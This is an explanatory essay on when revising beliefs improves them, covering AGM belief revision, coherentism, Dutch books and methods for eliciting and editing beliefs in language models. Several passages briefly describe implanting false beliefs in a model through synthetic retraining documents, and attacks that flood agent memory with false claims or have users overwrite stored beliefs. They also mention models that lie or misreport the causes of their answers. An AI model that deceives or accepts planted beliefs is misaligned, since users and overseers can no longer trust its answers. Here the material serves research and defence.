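# When is a revised set of beliefs better? Consistency, calibration, accuracy and the problem of checking them in artificial reasoners

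## What is a revised belief state, and what could "better" mean?

A belief state is everything a reasoner believes at one time, and a revision here is any change from one belief state to another. Logicians use "revision" more narrowly, for adding a statement to a set and removing whatever conflicts with it. People revise their beliefs when they read a timetable, notice that two of their opinions clash or rethink a problem. Artificial reasoners change in comparable ways. The ones researchers study most today are large language models, which are neural networks trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Whether a revision has made a belief state better is a question for epistemology, the part of philosophy concerned with knowledge and rational belief, though many of the methods used to study it come from statistics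 and computer science.

### Two models of a belief state

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) describes several ways to represent a belief state, two of which matter most here. One is a set of full beliefs, which are the statements the reasoner accepts outright. The reasoner suspends judgment on everything else. The other is a credence function, which gives each statement a number from 0 to 1 representing the reasoner's confidence in it.

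In a constructed example, a travel assistant holds three full beliefs: the ferry sails every day in June, it is June, and the ferry sails today. It then learns from a reliable notice that the ferry is not sailing today. It has to give up the third belief, and it cannot keep both of the others, because together they imply the third. Logic alone does not determine which of those two to drop.

Suppose the assistant instead has credences of 0.90 that the ferry sails daily in June, 0.95 that it is June and 0.93 that the ferry sails today. (These figures treat the first two statements as independent, and assume that if either is false the ferry is as likely as not to sail.) Conditionalization, a Bayesian rule, sets the new credence in a statement to the old credence in it given the evidence. When the assistant learns that the ferry is not sailing today, its credence in today's sailing falls to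 0, in the daily service to 0.310 and in its being June to 0.655, without its having to choose which of the first two statements to reject.

A threshold connects the two models. Following the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, let a true belief be worth R, a false one −W and suspended judgment nothing. At credence p, believing has an expected value of p × R − (1 − p) × W, which is positive when p exceeds W/(R + W). With R = 2 and W = 3, the threshold is 0.6, and the assistant should keep believing that it is June. With R = 1 and W = 2, the threshold is two thirds, and the assistant should suspend judgment. The evidence and the credences are the same in both cases, so the difference comes only from the values of R and W.

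A list of credences, one per statement, doesn't show how stable each belief is, so two belief states with identical credences can react differently to the next revision. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) imagine a model that gives equal support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" but also finds "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible, which makes its belief about Oslo more fragile. They measure a belief's stability by assuming, one at a time, each other statement that the model does not disbelieve, and counting how often the belief stays above its threshold. They tested 12 language models in three subject areas. In 83.3% of the model and subject combinations, the less stable of two equally strong beliefs moved more on average when challenged in conversation.

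### How belief states change

New evidence usually reaches a language model through its prompt, the text a user or developer gives it. The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed, so the change in belief lasts only as long as the conversation. A model can also revise its beliefs without new evidence, by repairing a contradiction or reasoning for longer. Longer reasoning can change beliefs considerably. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) had two models write five separate stretches of reasoning about the same case, then asked repeatedly for a probability after each. About half of the variation in the answers for a given case came from differences between the stretches of reasoning, although the models had received no new evidence.

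Developers can also change the model's weights. In model editing, they adjust the weights until the model completes a particular sentence differently, such as by giving a new title after "Beyoncé's latest album is". In retraining, the model learns from a whole body of new text. In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) doubt that a few steps of such adjustment amount to rational revision, because predicting the next word in a fixed body of text never required the model to fit new information into old beliefs. They add that models sometimes learn to rely more on informative sources, so models may already have some ability of this kind.

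### Better than what, and in what sense?

Suppose that it is June, that the ferry does not run on Tuesdays, and that we score only the assistant's three original statements, with 1 for a true belief and −2 for a false one. The old state had one true belief and two false ones, so it scores −3. Dropping all three beliefs scores 0, which is better than the old state but worse than keeping only the belief that it is June, which scores 1. However, at a credence of 0.655 that it is June, keeping that belief has an expected score of −0.035. Of all the ways to keep or drop these three beliefs, dropping them all is therefore the best choice on the evidence.

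Comparing the new belief state with the old one is the easiest of these, since both exist. Comparing rival revisions requires a way to rank them, and often there is none. Hase and colleagues ask whether a model that learns that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots should conclude that both are American, that both are Canadian or that both come from somewhere else.

The best state the evidence allows is even harder to identify. Defenders of the Uniqueness Thesis hold that any body of evidence makes exactly one belief state rational, but permissivists deny this. The best state also depends on background beliefs. Finding that a single non-black object is not a raven is weak support for "all ravens are black" if millions of objects remain unseen, but conclusive if it was the last one. Hase and colleagues avoided these problems by training a model from scratch on an artificial corpus for which they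 could calculate the correct posteriors, the credences after the evidence. Reaching the best state also takes time that a reasoner could spend on other tasks.

"Better" has three senses as well. A revised state may actually be closer to the truth, it may be expected to be closer given the evidence, or it may come from a sounder process. In another constructed case, three systems start with a credence of 0.5 that a patient has an infection. Nine in ten patients with the same test result have an infection, but this patient does not. The table gives the squared gap between credence and truth value (1 for true, 0 for false), so lower is better.

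| System | New credence | Gap in fact | Expected gap on the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No revision | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Uses the test result | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| Guesses from the bed number | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.73 |
| Gives 0.9 to every patient | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.09 |

The guess based on the bed number came closest to the truth, but only by luck. The system that used the test result moved further from the truth, but its revision was still the right one to make because the evidence supported it. The system that gives every patient 0.9 matches the test-based system on both scores, but it would have given the same answer after a negative test. We can detect this only by examining how it reaches its answers or by checking its answers for more patients.

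Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are language models rational?*, hold that truth is the standard belief itself sets, so a false belief is defective whatever its other benefits. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, also choose accuracy over reasonableness, but on more practical grounds. They admit that people control a model's training data and prompts, and so could trick it into terrible beliefs that its evidence supports. But they argue that reasonableness is much harder to test, and that true beliefs are what explain successful performance. Their argument is persuasive for a model's beliefs taken together, but accuracy is a poor guide to the quality of a single revision, which can turn out true or false largely by luck.

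### Where to look for a language model's beliefs

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. It computes a probability for every possible next token, draws one, appends it to the text and repeats. This procedure contains no list of beliefs, so researchers have to infer one. A system's elicited beliefs are those that researchers infer from its answers or stated probabilities, and they may differ from what its internal workings encode.

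*On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) describes three ways to elicit a credence from a language model. An experimenter can ask the model how confident it is that David Fincher directed *Fight Club* and take the percentage it gives. The experimenter can also ask who directed the film a hundred times and treat 95 answers of "Fincher" as a credence of about 0.95. A third way is to ask whether the claim is true or false and use the probability the model assigns to the token "True".

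None of these reliably measures a model's credence. A stated percentage is one random draw from several the model could have given. How often an answer recurs across repeated samples depends on temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the token probabilities. If a model has two possible answers and gives one of them 75% of the time at temperature 1, the same weights will produce that answer 90% of the time at temperature 0.5 and 63% at temperature 2. Keeling and Street accept that the temperature used in training is a non-arbitrary choice, but they know of no mechanism that would make the frequencies track a credence even then. Token probabilities measure how likely each word is to come next, which is different from how confident the model is that a claim is true.

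Hofweber and colleagues try to bridge that last gap by asking the model whether a claim holds. They add up the probabilities of every way of assenting ("yes", "sure" and so on) and divide by the total probability of assenting or dissenting. If assent has probability 0.30, dissent 0.10 and evasive replies the rest, the credence is 0.75. They offer this only as a measure of revealed belief, and it fails for a model that has learned to lie.

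A model can express 80% confidence in an album title by giving it a token probability of 0.8, or by producing, with probability 1, the title followed by "I am 80% sure". Hase and colleagues point out that an edit can change one of these without changing the other. Two experimenters could then disagree about whether the model had revised its belief, if each measured a different one.

Other researchers look for beliefs inside the network with a probe, a small separate model trained to predict from the network's internal activity whether a statement is true. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) combined probes with behavioural tests to see how deeply they could implant false claims, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B. When they put a claim in the model's instructions, the model used it in related tasks but often abandoned it when challenged, and the claim's internal representation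 stayed distinct from that of genuine knowledge. When they retrained the model on 40,000 generated documents that treated the claim as true, mixed with as many ordinary web documents, the belief usually survived debate and its internal representation resembled that of genuine knowledge. Blatant falsehoods were the exception. A model retrained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems but correctly marked it as false when asked to critique a passage containing it, so it is hard to say what the model believed about gravity.

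Probes can also fail. Herrmann and Levinstein report that one earlier probe's accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% once they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". The probe was therefore not detecting truth in general.

### Whether there are beliefs to find

A language model might be an agent with a single set of beliefs. It might instead be a simulator of many agents, having learned from many authors, with any beliefs belonging to the character it is simulating in a given context. Or it might be more like a database, in which case the people who built it are responsible for any contradictions. Hase and colleagues do not choose between these views, but explain why the choice matters for revision. When an edit fails to carry over to a new context, the editing method may be at fault, the model may be unable to keep its beliefs consistent,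 or it may only be reproducing its training text.

Sceptics argue that a model trained only to predict sequences does not really know anything. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses a system's goal with its means. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, yet humans came to track the truth in some domains. Hofweber and colleagues grant that a model trained only to predict text may represent the world, but hold that it generally lacks beliefs, because a false representation that predicted text well would still serve its function. They argue that further training that rewards truthfulness can give those representations a new function and so turn them into beliefs, though they concede that human raters can reward only what the raters think is true. The disagreement is over whether a state counts as a belief because of what it does or because of what it is for.

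Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for calling an internal representation belief-like, each a matter of degree:

- Accuracy: it is mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer.
- Coherence: it roughly obeys logic or the laws of probability, and survives rephrasing.
- Uniformity: it works the same way across subjects, from cities to arithmetic.
- Use: the model relies on it to produce its output, so tampering with it should degrade performance.

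No single standard is enough. An internal representation that tracks what most Westerners believe, rather than what is true, could still meet the standards of accuracy and coherence. The evidence on uniformity was mildly unfavourable when they wrote, because the internal direction that marked truth differed even between positive and negative statements about cities. They set no standard for how beliefs should change over time because they considered the question too unsettled in both philosophy and engineering.

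They also doubted that behaviour alone could reveal stable beliefs in a language model. Smolin and Wilder have since weakened that doubt. They asked nine models 16 differently framed questions about each of 500 cases in each of three tasks: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game and forecasting social science experiments. They inferred one number, the model's degree of belief, from some of its answers and used it to predict the others. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked outcomes correctly 80% to 95% of the time (chance is 50%). Weaker models did much worse. For the best models, one plainly stated probability recovered over 90% of this predictive power, which gives some support to relying on the probabilities that models state. But every task involved only a single yes-or-no unknown, and the answers could be predictable without being correct.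 Smolin and Wilder also acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all of these results and still deny that they show belief.

If an artificial reasoner has beliefs, what counts as revising them depends partly on who or what holds them. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, review the candidates: the model itself, the hardware running it, the model as it runs in one conversation, a thread that can pass between models, or a persona. They report Jonathan Birch's view that the persisting conversational partner is an illusion, because little more than the transcript links one computational step to the next. They reply that the model's attention mechanism carries far more forward than the transcript does, with 64,000 separate links feeding the prediction at the 101st token in Llama 3 70B. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) locates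 the mind in the character that a user and one or more models sustain between them. If each conversation has its own believer, two conversations that end in different answers are a disagreement between two reasoners rather than a revision by one.

Much can be measured without resolving these issues. An experimenter can ask a system the same questions before and after a change, with the same wording, temperature and sampling method, and repeat them enough times to average out chance. Scoring both sets of answers against ground truth, meaning correct answers obtained independently of the system, shows whether the elicited credences moved closer to the truth on those questions. This works for an agent, a simulator or a database. Further tests are needed to show whether the gain extends to other wordings or to what the system does with its answers. Whether an inner state improved is a separate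 question because, as Keeling and Street note, a model could give well-calibrated answers merely by imitating a well-calibrated person.

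## Does removing contradictions make beliefs better?

Full beliefs are consistent if they could all be true together. A reasoner that finds a contradiction among its beliefs therefore knows that at least one of them is false. Whether removing the contradiction improves its beliefs depends on which belief it gives up. The standard theory of that choice is the AGM model, which Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published in 1985.

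### The AGM model

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) explains, the model represents a belief state as a belief set K, which contains every sentence that follows logically from its members. No real reasoner draws all of those conclusions, so the philosopher Isaac Levi interpreted K as everything a reasoner is committed to believing. A belief set can change in three ways:

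- Expansion, K + p, adds the sentence p and removes nothing. Formally, K + p = Cn(K ∪ {p}), where Cn(X) means all the logical consequences of X.
- Contraction, K ÷ p, removes p, along with enough other sentences that the rest no longer imply it.
- Revision, K ∗ p, adds p and removes enough of the old beliefs to keep the result consistent. This is the narrower, logical sense of the word.

The Levi identity defines revision in terms of contraction and expansion: K ∗ p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p. The reasoner first gives up the denial of p and then adds p. A rational revision must satisfy six basic postulates.

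| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K ∗ p = Cn(K ∗ p) | The new set contains all its own consequences |
| Success | p ∈ K ∗ p | The reasoner accepts the new sentence |
| Inclusion | K ∗ p ⊆ K + p | The reasoner adds only p and what follows from p and its old beliefs |
| Vacuity | If ¬p ∉ K, then K ∗ p = K + p | If p conflicts with nothing, the reasoner gives up nothing |
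| Consistency | K ∗ p is consistent if p is | Revision never creates a contradiction, unless p is one itself |
| Extensionality | If p and q are logically equivalent, then K ∗ p = K ∗ q | The wording of the new sentence makes no difference |

Two supplementary postulates cover learning p and q together. They imply that K ∗ (p ∧ q) equals (K ∗ p) + q if q is compatible with K ∗ p.

These rules rest on the idea of minimal change, that a reasoner should give up beliefs only when it has to, and then as few as possible. The Recovery postulate applies this idea to contraction. It requires that K ⊆ (K ÷ p) + p, so removing p and then adding it back restores every original belief. Recovery is the most disputed of the postulates. Suppose someone reads that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then learns that the book is a novel and stops believing that she had any child. If a reliable source then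 tells them that she did have a child, Recovery requires them to believe again that she had both a son and a daughter. Contraction avoids this result if it works on a belief base, which lists only the sentences that the reasoner holds independently and omits those that merely follow from them.

To contract its beliefs K by a sentence p, a reasoner in the AGM model takes the largest parts of K that do not imply p, selects the best of these and keeps what they have in common. Both extreme versions go wrong. If the reasoner always selects a single part, revising by a sentence that contradicts K leaves it with a belief on every question its language can express, including those on which it had no opinion before. If it always selects all the parts, such a revision leaves it with only the new sentence and its consequences.

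Gärdenfors proposed that a ranking called epistemic entrenchment should determine which parts are best. Writing p ≤ q for "q is at least as entrenched as p", the ranking must meet five conditions:

- If p ≤ q and q ≤ r, then p ≤ r.
- If p implies q, then p ≤ q, because a reasoner cannot give up q and keep p.
- Either p ≤ (p ∧ q) or q ≤ (p ∧ q), because giving up a conjunction means giving up at least one of its parts.
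- If K is consistent, the sentences at the very bottom are exactly those outside K.
- Only logical truths can be at the very top.

Under an entrenchment ranking, a reasoner resolves a contradiction by giving up its less entrenched beliefs first. Contractions (removals of beliefs) based on such rankings are exactly the ones that satisfy all eight AGM postulates for contraction. However, entrenchment measures how useful a belief is in inquiry and deliberation. Gärdenfors wanted natural laws to outrank single facts because laws explain more, but explaining more does not make a belief more likely to be true.

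### One contradiction, three repairs

In a hypothetical example, a household robot believes that a lamp's battery is charged, that its bulb works, and that the lamp will light if both are true. The robot presses the switch, but the lamp stays dark. Giving up any one of the three beliefs would restore consistency, so each of these repairs is minimal. Now suppose that the battery was flat and the other two beliefs were true.

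| Belief given up | Falsehood kept | Truth discarded | What the robot can now infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | None | The battery is flat (true) |
| B | A | B | The bulb is broken (false) |
| If A and B, then C | A | The conditional | The lamp can stay dark with a charged battery and a working bulb (false) |

The robot can tell from the contradiction that at least one of its three beliefs is false, but not which one. Two of the three repairs keep the false belief and discard a true one. They also lead the robot to a new false belief, because the two beliefs it keeps, together with the dark lamp, imply that the discarded one was wrong. The AGM postulates permit all three repairs. A more cautious robot could treat the three beliefs as tied and drop them all, which would remove the false belief but also two true ones.

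An entrenchment ranking would settle the choice. If the robot ranks A below B and the conditional, and expects the lamp to light only because of these three beliefs, it gives up A. But the ranking needs a source, such as experience that batteries run flat more often than bulbs fail. *From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026) notes that the AGM model offers little guidance on how to obtain a ranking from users, data or experts. It adds that computing an exact revision is co-NP-complete in general, and so infeasible in practice for large collections of beliefs.

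Doyle (1991), in *Rational Belief Revision*, objected that the model requires a complete ranking of all propositions, when most of the knowledge in AI systems is too patchy and ambiguous to supply one. He also doubted the model's assumption that believing more is always better. He proposed instead that a reasoner choose among possible new belief states using whatever partial preferences it has, and it may find several equally acceptable. But he also proved that no method of combining such preferences satisfies every condition one would want of it.

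Minimal change also needs a defence, because keeping as many old beliefs as possible makes sense only if old beliefs deserve some protection. Epistemic conservatism is the view that already believing a claim gives a person some reason to go on believing it. Its supporters point to people who learned years ago that E = mc² and have forgotten the evidence, but still seem justified in believing it. Richard Feldman objected with the case of a detective who has equally good evidence against two suspects, Lefty and Righty. If the detective heard the evidence against Lefty first and came to believe Lefty was guilty, conservatism seems to allow him to keep that belief after hearing the evidence against Righty.

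Kevin McCain's version of conservatism avoids this result. A belief loses its protection once the reasons against it are as good as the reasons for it and its denial fits the person's other beliefs at least as well, so the detective has to suspend judgment. This amendment is sensible, but it doesn't help the robot decide which belief to give up. If the robot has equally good reasons for A, B and the conditional, conservatism protects all three equally.

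### When a contradiction is worth keeping

Suppose a lottery has 100 tickets and one winner, and a true belief scores 1 while a false one scores −9. The threshold for full belief is 9/(1 + 9), or 0.9. A reasoner's credence that any particular ticket will lose is 0.99, so it should believe that each ticket will lose. These 100 beliefs cannot all be true, but exactly 99 of them are, so they score 99 − 9 = 90 whichever ticket wins.

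Dropping the belief about ticket 100 makes the remaining beliefs consistent. The reasoner now scores 99 if ticket 100 wins and 98 − 9 = 89 if another ticket does. Its expected score is 0.01 × 99 + 0.99 × 89 = 89.1, which is 0.9 points lower than with the inconsistent beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the general case for n tickets, where a true belief earns R points and a false one loses W. No alternative is certain to beat the inconsistent beliefs as long as W is less than (n − 1) × R. In this example, W is 9 and (n − 1) × R is 99.

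With the same values, dropping every belief in a small contradiction is certain to improve the score. If n beliefs cannot all be true, at least one is false, so keeping them all scores at most (n − 1) − 9. This is negative whenever n is below 10, while dropping them all scores 0. The robot's contradiction involved four statements, counting the dark lamp, so keeping all four would have scored at most 3 − 9 = −6.

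Daniel Rothschild has proposed a weaker standard than consistency, which separates these two cases. Beliefs should be those that reach a fixed threshold under some coherent credences, meaning credences that obey the laws of probability. At a threshold of 0.9, the 100 lottery beliefs pass, because a credence of 0.99 in each is coherent. The robot's four statements fail, because coherent credences in four statements that cannot all be true add up to at most 3, so at least one is 0.75 or lower.

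Those who require consistency can reply that beliefs shouldn't be scored one at a time, because reasoners combine their full beliefs as premises. In classical logic a contradiction implies every sentence, so a reasoner who has inconsistent beliefs and accepts everything they imply must believe every statement and its denial. Each such pair contains one true belief and one false one, and scores 1 − 9 = −8. On this view, a reasoner should be 99% confident that ticket 17 will lose without fully believing it.

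This reply leads to a much lower score. A reasoner that accepts every consequence of its beliefs cannot drop just one lottery belief. If it drops the belief about ticket 100, the other 99 beliefs, together with the fact that some ticket wins, imply that ticket 100 will win. Believing that has an expected score of 0.01 − 0.99 × 9 = −8.9. Since the tickets are all alike, the reasoner has no grounds for treating them differently, so it ends up suspending judgment on every ticket and scoring 0 instead of 90.

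The reply also assumes that a reasoner's beliefs include everything that follows from them. A belief base does not include all its consequences, and two inconsistent belief bases can differ, so a contradiction in one part of a base need not spread to the rest. The case for strict consistency is therefore strong for a reasoner that freely combines its beliefs to draw conclusions, but much weaker for one that mostly uses them one at a time.

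### From consistency to mutual support

A consistent set of beliefs may still have little merit, since a random list of unrelated statements can be consistent. Risberg and Fogal (2025), in *Coherence and Incoherence*, argue for this reason that attitudes can avoid incoherence without being positively coherent. Here "coherence" means mutual support among beliefs, not the coherence of credences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* gives an example with three claims: John was at the scene of a robbery, he owns the type of gun the robber used, and he deposited a large sum of money the next day. None of these claims implies another, but if any two are true, the third is more likely.

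According to the coherence theory of justification, or coherentism, a belief is justified by how well it fits with the reasoner's other beliefs. Part of the theory's appeal is that it offers a way out of a regress in which every belief needs a reason, every reason needs a further reason, and justification never ends. Laurence BonJour argued in 1985 that justification belongs primarily to a whole system of beliefs, so the regress never starts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentism in Epistemology* also describes views that give coherence a smaller role, on which it only strengthens beliefs that already have some other support, or on which incoherence only rules beliefs out.

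Critics object that a coherent story may have no connection to the world. A good novel is highly coherent, and for any coherent system of beliefs there could be an equally coherent one that is incompatible with it. Most coherentists respond by giving a special role to beliefs close to experience, such as reports of what someone has seen. This leaves open whether those beliefs need some credibility of their own before coherence can help.

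C. I. Lewis thought that agreement between independent witnesses makes their story more probable only if each report has some credibility of its own. BonJour thought that agreement could do this even if the individual reports had none. In a constructed case, the initial probability that John was at the scene is 0.2, and each of two independent witnesses is twice as likely to report seeing him if he was there as if he was not. One report raises the probability to 0.33, and a second raises it to 0.5. If each witness is instead equally likely to report seeing John whether or not he was there, the probability stays at 0.2 even after both reports.

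Erik Olsson proved in 2002 that this holds generally under two conditions. First, the witnesses must be independent: once we know whether the claim is true, learning of one report must not change the probability of the other. Second, each report on its own must leave the probability of the claim unchanged. Then P(A | E₁, E₂) = P(A), where A is the claim and E₁ and E₂ are the reports. So when witnesses are independent, their agreement can make a claim more probable only if the individual reports already have some credibility.

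### Does more coherence make truth more likely?

Lewis's position still allows that a more coherent set of reports may be more likely to be true, if the reports are independent and each has some credibility. Testing this requires a measure of coherence. One candidate for two reports, A and B, is their overlap, P(A ∧ B)/P(A ∨ B). If two witnesses both name John, their reports have an overlap of 1. If one says "John or James" and the other says "John or Mary", and each of the three is equally likely to be the only culprit, the overlap is one third.

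Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann in 2003, and Olsson in 2005, proved that no informative measure of this kind guarantees that a more coherent set is more likely to be true. Their results are surprising because they hold under conditions that favour coherence: the reports are independent and individually credible, and the compared sets come from equally reliable sources. The proofs also assume that a set's degree of coherence depends only on the probabilities of what the reports claim.

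Bovens and Hartmann compared two sets of three claims with the same prior probability and equally reliable sources. They found that one set is more likely to be true when reliability is low, and the other when it is high. A measure based only on the claims must rank the two sets the same way in both cases, so its ranking is wrong at some level of reliability.

Olsson considered two witnesses who make the same report. He showed that whenever a measure gives different degrees of coherence under two assignments of probability, there is an initial probability of reliability at which the less coherent case is more likely to be true. Unlike Bovens and Hartmann, he let the prior probability of the report vary, and in his detailed proof the reports can change how reliable the witnesses seem.

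Some philosophers reject the assumptions behind these results. Michael Huemer, who had argued against BonJour in 1997, later changed his mind. In *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?* he defends two coherentist theses together, that no belief has justification independent of other beliefs and that coherence justifies some beliefs. The two theses are compatible with probability theory if independence and a report's lack of credibility are defined differently. But Huemer showed only that coherence can justify beliefs under his definitions, not that it must, and the standard definition of independence has proved useful in many other fields.

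Igor Douven and Wouter Meijs, among others, want to hold more factors fixed when comparing two sets. Resisting the theorems this way probably requires the fewest concessions, but anyone who holds enough fixed will make coherence track truth by definition. Poston (2021), in *Coherence & Confirmation*, questions how much the proofs show about justification. He sees BonJour's defeat as a product of the probabilistic framework, which Paul Thagard's theory of explanatory coherence does not share. But Thagard's theory gives reports of observation some acceptability of their own, so it does little to help anyone who wants coherence alone to justify beliefs.

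Other philosophers accept the theorems and look for a weaker connection between coherence and truth. In Staffan Angere's computer simulations, the more coherent set was usually also the more probable one for almost all the established measures of coherence. This suggests that coherence is fallible evidence of truth, provided that the reports are independent and have some credibility to begin with. Incoherence is useful too, since it often gives a reasoner good grounds to reconsider its beliefs, as the dark lamp did for the robot.

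### How built systems choose what to give up

Programmers faced the robot's problem before the AGM model existed. In 1979 Jon Doyle described a truth maintenance system, a program that records a justification for each belief, made up of the other beliefs it rests on. When the program withdraws a premise, it also withdraws any belief that has no other support. When it finds a contradiction, it can trace the justifications back to the assumptions that led to it. This narrows the search for the faulty assumption but may still leave several candidates.

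These records contain information that a set of beliefs alone does not. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs independently, while Bob's belief about Smith rests on his belief that she will vote for the subsidy if and only if her party supports it. When they learn that the party will oppose the subsidy, Abe still expects Smith to vote for it, but Bob now expects her not to.

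Truth maintenance has returned in the design of language-model agents, which carry out tasks over many steps and store notes for later use. On their own, such agents may be very poor at withdrawing what they should. *NAQD Env* (2026) tested three models on 350 scenarios, using three different prompts, under a policy that stated what depended on what. The models made at most 6% of the withdrawals the policy required, and only one of 3,150 attempts was fully correct. Three models are a small sample, but the result suggests that agents need a separate mechanism for this job.

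Tracking which statements depend on which works well when the recorded dependencies are correct. *Grounded Continuation* (2026) describes a program that checks whether a model's next statement is still supported by what the conversation has established. Given the correct dependencies, the program found every statement affected by a retraction, including indirect dependents that a one-step search missed. Each query took less than a microsecond in conversations of up to 2,000 turns.

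Obtaining correct records is harder. In *PACMI* (2026), a truth maintenance system for memories written in ordinary language, a language model has to infer how new evidence bears on old memories. In *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026), a model extracts the justifications from dialogue while seeing only part of the memory store. *Keep Your Receipts* (2026) warns that classical truth maintenance assumed correct justifications, and that this assumption holds only unevenly for beliefs produced by a language model, partly because a model's explanation can misrepresent what caused its answer. Asking a second model whether the evidence supports a stored belief does not solve this, because what matters is whether the original model would still have formed the belief from the remaining evidence. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) points out that an agent's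 beliefs may be spread across its memory, its summaries, the documents it retrieves and its model's weights, so one set of records may not cover them all.

Even perfect records show only which other beliefs to drop once a belief is rejected. To choose which belief to reject, a system also needs a rule for resolving conflicts, and every such rule makes assumptions about sources. The Success postulate requires the system to always accept the newest information, which is reasonable only if the newest source is the most reliable. Logicians have developed alternatives that let a system reject new information, such as David Makinson's screened revision, which accepts a new sentence only if it is compatible with a protected core of existing beliefs. This assumes that the core is sound.

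Cochinescu (2026), in *Truth for Believable AI*, built a belief store with explicit rules of this kind around a small language model. When a new claim contradicts a stored one, the system keeps the claim with the higher confidence. When a user corrects a stored belief, the system accepts the correction if its confidence in the belief is below 0.75 or if a collection of documents supports the user. It accepted 44% of true corrections to beliefs it held and 15% of false ones, so the rule helped somewhat. But a hostile user can overwrite any belief below the confidence threshold, even one that the documents support. The rules also rely on more confident beliefs being more likely to be true, which is doubtful here. The system's confidence is the lower of two estimates, one of them based on the probabilities of the words in the model's answer. In a test with only 60 facts, when answers were worded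 to reflect that estimate alone, the confidence they expressed was worse than chance at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones.

Nous, the memory system in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026), relies more heavily on where a claim came from. It limits confidence in a claim to the level of trust assigned to its source, however convincing the content looks. Attacks that flooded the memory with false claims never succeeded against this rule, but always succeeded against simpler designs. The protection fails if the system doesn't keep a record of sources when it derives new notes from old ones, because a planted claim can then return as the agent's own conclusion. It also depends on assigning the right level of trust to each source, which consistency among the claims cannot guarantee.

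## What do coherent probabilities guarantee?

The counterpart of consistency for credences is coherence, which means obeying the laws of probability. No credence may be below 0, and every logical truth must have a credence of 1. When two statements cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true must equal the sum of their separate credences. Credences in a statement and its denial must therefore add up to 1. One classic argument for obeying these laws concerns bets, and another concerns accuracy.

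### Dutch books

In a constructed example, a weather program has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and a credence of 0.6 that it will not. The program treats each credence as the price at which it would buy or sell a bet that pays 1 dollar if the statement is true. A bettor sells the program both bets for 1.20 dollars. Exactly one bet pays out, so the program loses 20 cents whether or not it rains. If both credences were 0.4, the bettor would buy both bets for 80 cents and collect a dollar, and the program would again lose 20 cents. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book.

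If a reasoner's betting prices violate the laws of probability, some set of bets at those prices guarantees the reasoner a loss. Frank Ramsey mentioned this danger in passing in the 1920s, and Bruno de Finetti proved the theorem and made it the basis of his theory of probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* describes how to construct such bets for each law. For example, suppose that A and B cannot both be true, and that the reasoner's prices are a for a bet on A, b for a bet on B and r for a bet on "A or B". If r is more than a + b, a bettor can sell the reasoner the bet on "A or B" and buy the other two. The payouts cancel, and the reasoner loses r − a − b. If r is less than a + b, the bettor reverses each trade.

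In 1955, John Kemeny and Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse of the Dutch book theorem, that if the prices obey the laws of probability, no finite set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss. The case for coherence needs this result too, because the theorem alone leaves open the possibility that coherent reasoners are also vulnerable to Dutch books.

Critics reply that a reasoner can refuse to bet. Hájek, in *Dutch Book Arguments*, compares the threat of a sure loss to the possibility of dying painfully in Venice, which only people who go there face but which is hardly a reason to stay away. The incoherent program could also make a guaranteed profit if someone took the losing side of the same bets. The argument also assumes that a set of bets is worth the sum of what each bet is worth alone, which is false for someone who needs the winnings from both bets to afford a bus ticket.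 Finally, losing money is a practical harm. If the police tortured everyone with incoherent credences, incoherence would be unwise, but that would not make it a fault in anyone's beliefs.

Ramsey and de Finetti took incoherence to be a kind of inconsistency, and this is the more persuasive reading. The two weather bets together are worth exactly $1, but the program prices them at $1.20 in total. The bettor only exposes a conflict that was already there. Even on this reading, the argument does not connect coherence with truth.

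### Accuracy dominance

The accuracy argument makes that connection. The Brier score of a belief state is the average of the squared gaps between its credences and the truth values, so a lower score is better. If it rains, the program's gaps are 0.4 and 0.6, and its score is (0.16 + 0.36)/2 = 0.26. If it stays dry, the gaps swap and the score is the same.

| Credence in rain | Credence in no rain | Coherent? | Score if it rains | Score if it does not |
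|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | No | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | Yes | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | Yes | 0.01 | 0.81 |

Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 score better than the program's whatever happens. One belief state dominates another if it scores better in every possible case. De Finetti proved that under the Brier score every incoherent state is dominated. James Joyce used this idea in 1998 to argue for coherence. He argued that a reasoner who cares about truth shouldn't hold credences that are certain to be less accurate than others it could hold.

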